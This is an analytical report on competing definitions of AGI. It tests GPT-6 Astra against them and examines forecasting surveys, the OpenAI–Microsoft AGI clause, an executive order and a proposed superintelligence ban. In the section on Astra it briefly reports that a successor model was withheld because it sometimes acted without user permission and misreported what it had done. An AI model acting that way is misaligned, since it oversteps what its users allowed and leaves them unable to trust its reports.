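Anthropic's J-space experiments cast some doubt on this answer, since Claude kept some language skills after losing most of its ability to reason in unspoken steps.

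But Agüera y Arcas's argument can hold even if language and reasoning are separable. A patient who loses her speech keeps abilities she acquired before the loss. Her case shows that an adult can reason without language, but it doesn't show whether a network can learn to reason by predicting text.

The larger problem is that a model can become fluent long before it masters everything that language describes. GPT-4 wrote excellent English but usually failed to decode a simple cipher when the hidden sentence was an unlikely one. Predicting all text perfectly might well require general intelligence, but no model does that. People also do many things that nobody has fully put into words, such as judging a patient's condition by sight.

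### The argument in *Nature*

In early 2026 *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

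Chen and colleagues compare the evidence with three increasingly demanding standards, according to an account by Erika Johnson for the University of California. The first is adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at an olympiad and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think leading models meet the first two. They don't require the third, because hardly any people meet it and we still credit people with general intelligence.

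They answer most objections by asking whether we would apply the same standard to a person. To the objection that models confidently state falsehoods, they reply that people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models also need enormous amounts of training, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. They compare models, which rarely act unless asked, to the Oracle of Delphi, which was the same in this respect.

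Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* collects replies from philosophers. Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour cannot define intelligence, because a large enough look-up table could give the right reply to anything typed on a keyboard without being intelligent. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible 20-word strings, so the table would need 10¹⁸⁰ entries to cover three such strings in a row, while the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build such a table but says this doesn't affect the conceptual point.

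Maudlin is right that good answers don't guarantee intelligence by definition. But the table's size matters when we treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence. No computer could hold the table, so a machine that handles unpredictable questions well must be doing something other than looking up answers in it. Maudlin adds that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers and be much smaller than the table, and he cites language models as proof. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show.

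Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call Maudlin's objection "prescriptive", because it requires a system to work in a certain way as well as pass the test. They think critics should improve the test instead. That seems right for definitions of AGI based on results. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, for example, even the look-up table would score highly.

Daniel Story makes the more damaging objection that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, a machine without a body cannot do it. They could reply that "almost all" allows such exceptions, but then they need to say how many.

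Will Conner suggests that general intelligence requires the ability to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and he considers the comparison with the Oracle hasty. The Oracle example shows that we might call something intelligent even if it never takes the initiative, but not that it would be an AGI, since OpenAI's charter, for example, requires a "highly autonomous" system. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly objects that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing.

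### The announcements about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended the briefing by welcoming them to "the AGI era". But he left people to decide for themselves whether the model qualified as AGI.

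Brockman was less definite about the date in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought that one of three models, the previous one, Astra or the next, would cross "most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but he said it hadn't happened like that. He also said that whether a system stores memories in its weights or in notes is a detail, as long as it can learn and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, because they think workarounds such as notes hide a missing ability.

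Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without defining the term. He had said in March that AGI "has already been achieved" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). If he was right in March, AGI did not arrive with Astra, unless he meant something different by the term in September.

The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's post also mentioned the next 400,000 chips. His financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that AGI has arrived, but the only evidence he offered was the number of chips.

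### What the sceptics find missing

Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies adopted the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet. He said it should be more compact than a person, read far less and still learn and reason much better. Like Chollet, he is asking for efficiency. The example of the slow chess master is a fair answer when judging what a system can do now, but a poor one when judging how it will cope with something new, because a slow learner is at a disadvantage when there is little to learn from.

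Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, has used Astra and says it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He also says it lacks a creative spark. A machine that could do everything Goertzel can would be an AGI by most definitions, so being unable to do more than he can doesn't count against Astra. Its creativity is harder to assess. Axios reports that Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, but does not say how much of the idea came from the model.

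In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to the *Nature* comment, arguing that high benchmark scores show little about how a system copes with unfamiliar situations, partly because developers train models on similar questions. They also cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but people held back when the evidence was thin, while the models answered confidently even when the researchers had told them the evidence was uncertain. The finding is useful because the ratings alone would not have shown this difference.

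Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but this is a forecast, and the economic effect of a technology also depends on how quickly firms adopt it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that defining AGI by benchmarks or paid work has recently weakened its meaning. But Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known, already included the ability to replace people at work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues present Legg and Hutter's definition, which is based only on an agent's behaviour, as closer to the original meaning, but then argue that behaviour alone is not enough to show intelligence.

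*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that AGI is impossible. It rejects the argument, used by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, that a neural network can approximate anything a computer can calculate. The objection is partly right, because the approximation theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. But AGI could still be possible even if this argument for it fails.

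### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus has also committed himself to a test. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, which they describe in Marcus and Brundage, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. They listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality:

1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it.
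2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
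8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check.

Ten separate systems would not count, though developers may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage would have to put the chance of success above about 91% for the bet to favour him.

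A reader of the post objected that tasks 7 to 9 verge on superintelligence. Passing requires eight of the ten tasks, so a system must succeed at one or more of these three, which almost no person could do. The test is much better at confirming AGI than at ruling it out, because a machine could fail and still be as general as an ordinary person. Marcus and Brundage called success strong evidence of generality but did not say that failure would disprove it.

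### Astra by each definition

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which holds conferences on the subject, assessed Astra against many proposed tests of AGI. Its report says that no test is generally accepted. The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the report match those ARC Prize published. The report also repeats that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, but doesn't mention that Astra did so with the provider adapter, which let the model keep its reasoning between moves.

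For the Turing test, the society's table lists "prior GPT evidence" instead of a result for Astra. This evidence is suggestive at best, because GPT-4.5 passed only when researchers gave it a persona, and another model from the same company could do better or worse. The society makes a similar point about a proposed proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped formalise and check it.

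The table below applies the main definitions to Astra itself. "Not tested" means that no published result decides the case.

| Definition | Evidence | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing: interrogators cannot tell it from a person | GPT-4.5 passed, but there is no result for Astra | Not tested |
| Nilsson: can do the jobs people do, including physical ones | It completed 20.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index | No |
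| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous and better than people at most economically valuable work | The same result, from a sample of remote projects only | No |
| DeepMind's "Emerging AGI": at least equal to an unskilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT this rating in 2023 | Yes |
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI": at least equal to the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | OpenAI reports 97.6% on very hard mathematics and 72.6% on computer use, but there is no agreed list of tasks | Not tested |
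| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten areas of mental ability | GPT-5 scored 57%, but there is no score for Astra | Not tested |
| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Nobody can calculate the exact score, and there is no pass mark | Not tested |
| ARC Prize: learns any skill a person can, as efficiently | It scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, but only on games | Not tested |
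| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: competent at many tasks it was not trained for | They thought the models of 2023 already qualified | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues: does almost all human cognitive tasks, judged by conversation and expert work | They thought the models of early 2026 already qualified | Yes |
| Marcus and Brundage: does eight of ten tasks | The judges have not ruled | Not tested |

The verdict on the charter is less certain than the one on Nilsson's test. The Remote Labor Index contains a lot of design and audio work, which models do badly, and a machine could fail at that work and still do most other jobs well. But the charter also requires autonomy. Infobae reports that on 28 September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it sometimes acted without the user's permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. That was a different model, but the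 decision suggests that OpenAI had not yet solved the problem of letting such systems work alone.

Astra meets three definitions of AGI, but the people who proposed or applied those definitions thought earlier models had already met all three. So none of these definitions supports the claim that AGI arrived in September 2026. Astra improved most on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize said it was not calling the model AGI.

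### Moving goalposts

People who think AGI exists often accuse sceptics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. Musser agrees that the field used to redefine the boundary between people and machines after each advance, as it did with chess, Go and chatbots. Forrester accuses Marcus of this in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but he answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

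He and Brundage published the tasks 20 months before Astra's release and ten months before the definition, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra. They also made the list easier by leaving out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. But Forrester is right that a well-educated adult could not meet the standard set by the tasks.

Researchers can adopt a new test of general intelligence without changing the standard for it. Deep Blue won at chess but could do nothing else, so they had good reason to look for a better test of the same ability. Sceptics change the standard when they start requiring something they had not previously thought necessary, especially if most people can't do it either.

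Companies have moved the standard in the other direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems "generally smarter than humans". This omits the charter's references to autonomy and work. According to Spyglass, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in the September briefing. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions exposed serious flaws in its claims about Astra.

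Businesses can also raise the standard for AGI. Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders judge AGI by profitability, and so demand perfect reliability or instant learning, which nobody expects of a person. Customers have good reason to want a reliable product, but a person can be forgetful and still have general intelligence.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Bach and Agüera y Arcas would agree that language models read far more than any person and can attempt almost any task someone describes. They disagree about whether a system that learns so inefficiently should be called AGI. The arguments about bodies and look-up tables are also partly about how to use the term. Majumdar similarly calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools.

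Other disagreements would remain. Marcus and Brundage disagree about what will happen by the end of 2027. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that Astra could not do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can, a claim anyone could test. Researchers could also repeat the news-source experiment to see whether Astra is still overconfident when it has little evidence.

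Reliability is probably the most important factual question. Infobae reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time at software tasks that take an expert about 12 hours. It succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 70 minutes. The 12-hour figure might impress someone who checks all of the model's work, but even an 80% success rate would be too low for most jobs done unsupervised. Infobae suggests that people who say AGI is here usually mean a system that does well-defined tasks under supervision, while those who deny it usually mean one that people can trust to work alone. Both could be right about Astra. Better reliability tests could show how close it is to working alone, but they wouldn't settle which kind of system people should call AGI.

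## What the definition does to forecasts, contracts and laws

Disagreement about what "AGI" means has practical effects when forecasts, contracts or laws depend on the term. A forecaster who predicts a date for AGI has to say what will happen on that date. A company may have agreed to change its payments when AGI arrives, and a prosecutor may one day have to prove that someone built a banned system.

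### Two dates from the same researchers

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report on the results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

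These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. All occupations should therefore be automatable by the time HLMI arrives, but the researchers put this 56 years later. The gap was about 105 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. It is much smaller for low probabilities. In 2023, the researchers gave a 10% chance to HLMI by 2027 and to full automation by 2037.

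*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that forecasts put full automation later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told people to consider when automating occupations would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. AI Impacts does not know why the gap between the dates is so large, though it thinks the definitions and the way it asked the questions may contribute.

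One plausible reason is that the two questions bring different examples to mind. "Every task" is abstract, so people may think of typical tasks. In earlier rounds, people answered the question about occupations only after giving dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and naming a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. This draws attention to the hardest job to automate, which determines when all jobs are automatable.

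The word "every" also makes a larger difference than people tend to expect. Suppose there are 40 kinds of work, and each has a 97% chance of being automatable by 2042. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 40 are automatable is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%. The real probability would be higher, because one breakthrough could automate many kinds of work at once. But forecasters who base their answer for all work on a typical kind will still give too early a date. If they did so here, 2042 may be a reasonable forecast for machines that can do most tasks but too early for machines that can do every task.

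The survey has other weaknesses. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 e-mail addresses, got 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. It drew its sample from people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, so the sample probably under-represents researchers at the top AI companies, which now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. Researchers gave them at about the time models trained to reason at length first did well on Chollet's grid puzzles.

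### Questions about different machines

Some questions get different dates because they describe different machines. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has long-running questions on "weakly general AI" and on the "first general AI system". For the first question, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test held in text
- get at least 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns
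- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The "first general AI system" has to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, and solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems from job interviews. It also has to control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

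On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed forecast dates of August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one. The four-year gap makes sense because robots still lag behind language models.

Precise criteria can still exclude a very capable system. The question about weakly general AI requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers train language models on much of the internet, so most models probably fail this requirement, and an outsider could hardly check. A model could therefore solve research-level mathematics and still not qualify. Some of the wait until 2028 may be for someone to train and test a system in the required way, rather than for systems to become more capable.

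The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects), uses a more demanding definition of AGI. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the April and May 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

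The experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives at all, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Together, these put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%, so 2050 is not the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not. The question also depends on what the panel agrees about, and the panel might take years to recognise a system that met the definition, since researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists.

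In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, says 22.3% thought such a system already existed.

The table compares the newest results.

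| Question | What has to happen | Date of forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews: AGI | A system does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | October 2026 | 22% say it exists, and another 44% expect it within five years |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | One system passes a text Turing test, a pronoun test, SAT mathematics and a video game | July 2026 | August 2028 |
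| Metaculus: first general AI system | One system passes a longer Turing test, exams and programming problems, and can build a model car | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts: HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | Most of the panel agree that a system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
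| AI Impacts: full automation of labor | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2098 |

Two surveys can also use the same name for different things. *High-level machine intelligence*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports that Americans surveyed in 2018 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026, decades earlier than experts did. GovAI had asked the public about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, while AI Impacts had asked experts about every task. The difference in definitions accounts for some of the gap, though the public was probably too optimistic even about the easier target, since robots cannot yet do most physical work cheaply.

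### Wording and real disagreement

The best way to measure the effect of wording is to change the question while keeping the people and the date the same. AI Impacts comes close by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups of researchers. The forecast dates for its two questions were 56 years apart.

Surveys that used the same wording in different years show how much opinions have moved. The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. Most of the change, from 2059 to 2047, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT came out between those two. Some of the movement may also reflect changes in who answered.

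Different groups that answer the same question at the same time can give surprisingly similar forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters were only three years apart. In these comparisons, wording made a much bigger difference than anything else. Not every pair of forecasts allows us to isolate the effect of wording. Metaculus' 2032 and the institute's 2050 come from different people answering different questions, so nobody can say how much of the 18-year gap is due to each.

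A group's median also hides disagreement within the group. All the researchers in the Cybernews survey saw the same definition, yet 22.3% said that AGI existed and 3.9% said that it was impossible. Some may have interpreted the phrase "a wide range" differently. They also disagreed about how to build AGI, with 52.4% saying it needed a fundamental breakthrough and 19.4% saying current methods were enough. The answers are slightly inconsistent, since about 23 people said AGI already exists but only about 20 said current methods are enough to reach it.

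Questions that don't mention AGI make real disagreement about progress easier to see. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18%, presumably from the superforecasters' 8%, for a future in which AI did better than human researchers on projects that take a month. The superforecasters' doubts therefore seem to be partly about whether AI will become that good at research soon, which the two groups could check as new results came in.

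### Forecasts of particular abilities

Many forecasters now avoid the word "AGI" and instead predict when AI will have a particular ability. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning a system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. It has a separate milestone for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first milestone leaves out law, medicine and housework because the project is mainly interested in how soon AI could speed up its own development. That could have large consequences even if the same system could not do other jobs, such as teaching young children.

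Mertens and colleagues' forecast about office work is easier to check. They estimate that in the second quarter of 2024, AI models succeeded at about 60% of text-based job tasks that take a person around an hour and a half, and that by the third quarter of 2025 this had risen to more than 70%. If the trend continues, they expect models to complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, at a quality that is just good enough. They specify the kind of task, the required quality, the success rate and their assumption about progress, so researchers could repeat the evaluations in 2030 and find out whether the forecast was right.

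Such forecasts are also more useful for making decisions. A law firm deciding how many trainees to hire would learn much more from a forecast about drafting contracts than from a date for AGI, since AI might draft contracts well many years before it met a strict definition of AGI, or still draft them badly after meeting a loose one.

Forecasts about particular abilities can miss what people wanted to know. Metaculus' criteria for weakly general AI are all particular abilities, and they now look like a poor guide to how general a system is. A forecast about text-based tasks also doesn't cover jobs that depend on dealing with people or on noticing that something is wrong before anyone asks. Someone who wants to know when most people could lose their jobs still has to combine many such forecasts and decide what counts as "most", a question OpenAI's charter also leaves open.

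### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft gave the term AGI legal force when Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft received rights only to the technology that OpenAI developed before reaching AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, using the definition in the company's charter. The clause was meant to keep a very powerful technology under the control of OpenAI's non-profit board.

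It also gave each company a financial interest in the meaning of "AGI". OpenAI could cut off Microsoft, its largest investor, by announcing that it had built AGI, so Microsoft had good reason to want a strict test. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have reached AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit.

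Accountants can measure profit, so this test is much easier to apply than the charter's definition. But profit doesn't measure a machine's abilities. A company could make $100 billion from a narrow product such as the iPhone, or build a machine that does everything a person can and still lose money because competitors sell something similar for less. This may not have mattered for the contract, since the companies needed to know when Microsoft had earned enough, not whether a machine was intelligent.

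In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI by OpenAI. They also reduced the consequences of such an announcement. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

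A panel prevents one company from deciding alone, but its members would still need a definition, and the companies did not publish one. GPT-6 Astra meets some proposed definitions of AGI and fails others, so the outcome might have depended on which experts were chosen.

The panel now matters much less because, under terms the companies announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a fixed total. OpenAI's president said in September that he thought AGI had arrived, but the payments did not depend on whether he was right.

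### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which changes the American government's vocabulary without changing what the law covers. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and other official communications. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he explained the change by saying the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

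The order printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That definition, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. An e-mail filter that predicts which messages are junk and moves them to another folder would seem to qualify. In an official report, the filter would therefore count as Super Intelligence, although no researcher would call it even an AGI.

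The order has little legal effect for now. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that it changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and carries no penalties. In November, however, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal process, including a cost analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

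The order could matter more because of the new definition it requests. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislation defining "Super Intelligence" to reflect what today's most advanced systems can do. The proposal has to consider whether the new definition should change or replace the existing one for artificial intelligence. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal, and only Congress can make it law.

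Changing the definition could change which systems other laws cover. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* lists several laws that might be affected, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the laws behind federal work on AI standards. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in all of them with a term that covered only the most capable models, a program that helps a bank decide who gets a loan might fall outside rules that now apply to it, even though its decisions would affect people as much as before.

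### The Casar-Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for some reckless violations. The House and Senate versions are both in committee. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

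*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that definition, the bill would have banned AGI as most people understand it, as well as superintelligence. By 23 September the definition had changed to AI that "exceeds" human abilities "across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

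The change makes a large difference for GPT-6 Astra. A prosecutor would have a strong case under the first wording, because Astra does well at very hard mathematics and the ARC-AGI-3 games, and can write software and discuss law or medicine. The phrase about easy modification would have strengthened the case, since Astra did much better at the games when testers changed the software around it.

Under the second wording, the result depends on which humans are used for comparison and what counts as a domain. Astra probably exceeds the average adult in most school and university subjects. It probably doesn't exceed professionals in most kinds of work, since it completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. It clearly doesn't exceed the best specialist in each field, which is the comparison usually meant by superintelligence. American courts can strike down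 a criminal law that doesn't give people fair warning of what it forbids, so a ban that used this wording would be open to challenge unless the full law or later rules made it more precise.

The part about disempowering humanity addresses the danger directly, without having to define intelligence. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so evaluators would have to rely on simulations and on tests of narrower abilities, such as hacking.

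The bill also restricts systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify their own functions. Read literally, the deception criterion would cover some older systems, such as GPT-4.5, which passed the Turing test by posing as a person.

The pause on advanced AI uses a numerical limit instead. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill generally counts a system as advanced if its training used at least 10²⁵ calculations, a limit that the head of the new department would adjust every year. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens.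 The estimate for the version with 405 billion weights is therefore 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit. The estimate for the version with 70 billion weights is about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is under it.

A developer can do this calculation before training begins, so the limit gives much clearer warning than the definition of superintelligence does. But it measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do. The larger Llama model, from 2024, counts as advanced even though it is far less capable than Astra. As training methods improve, a developer might build a much better model with less computing and stay under the limit. Lowering the limit every year would help, but it would also cover more harmless systems.
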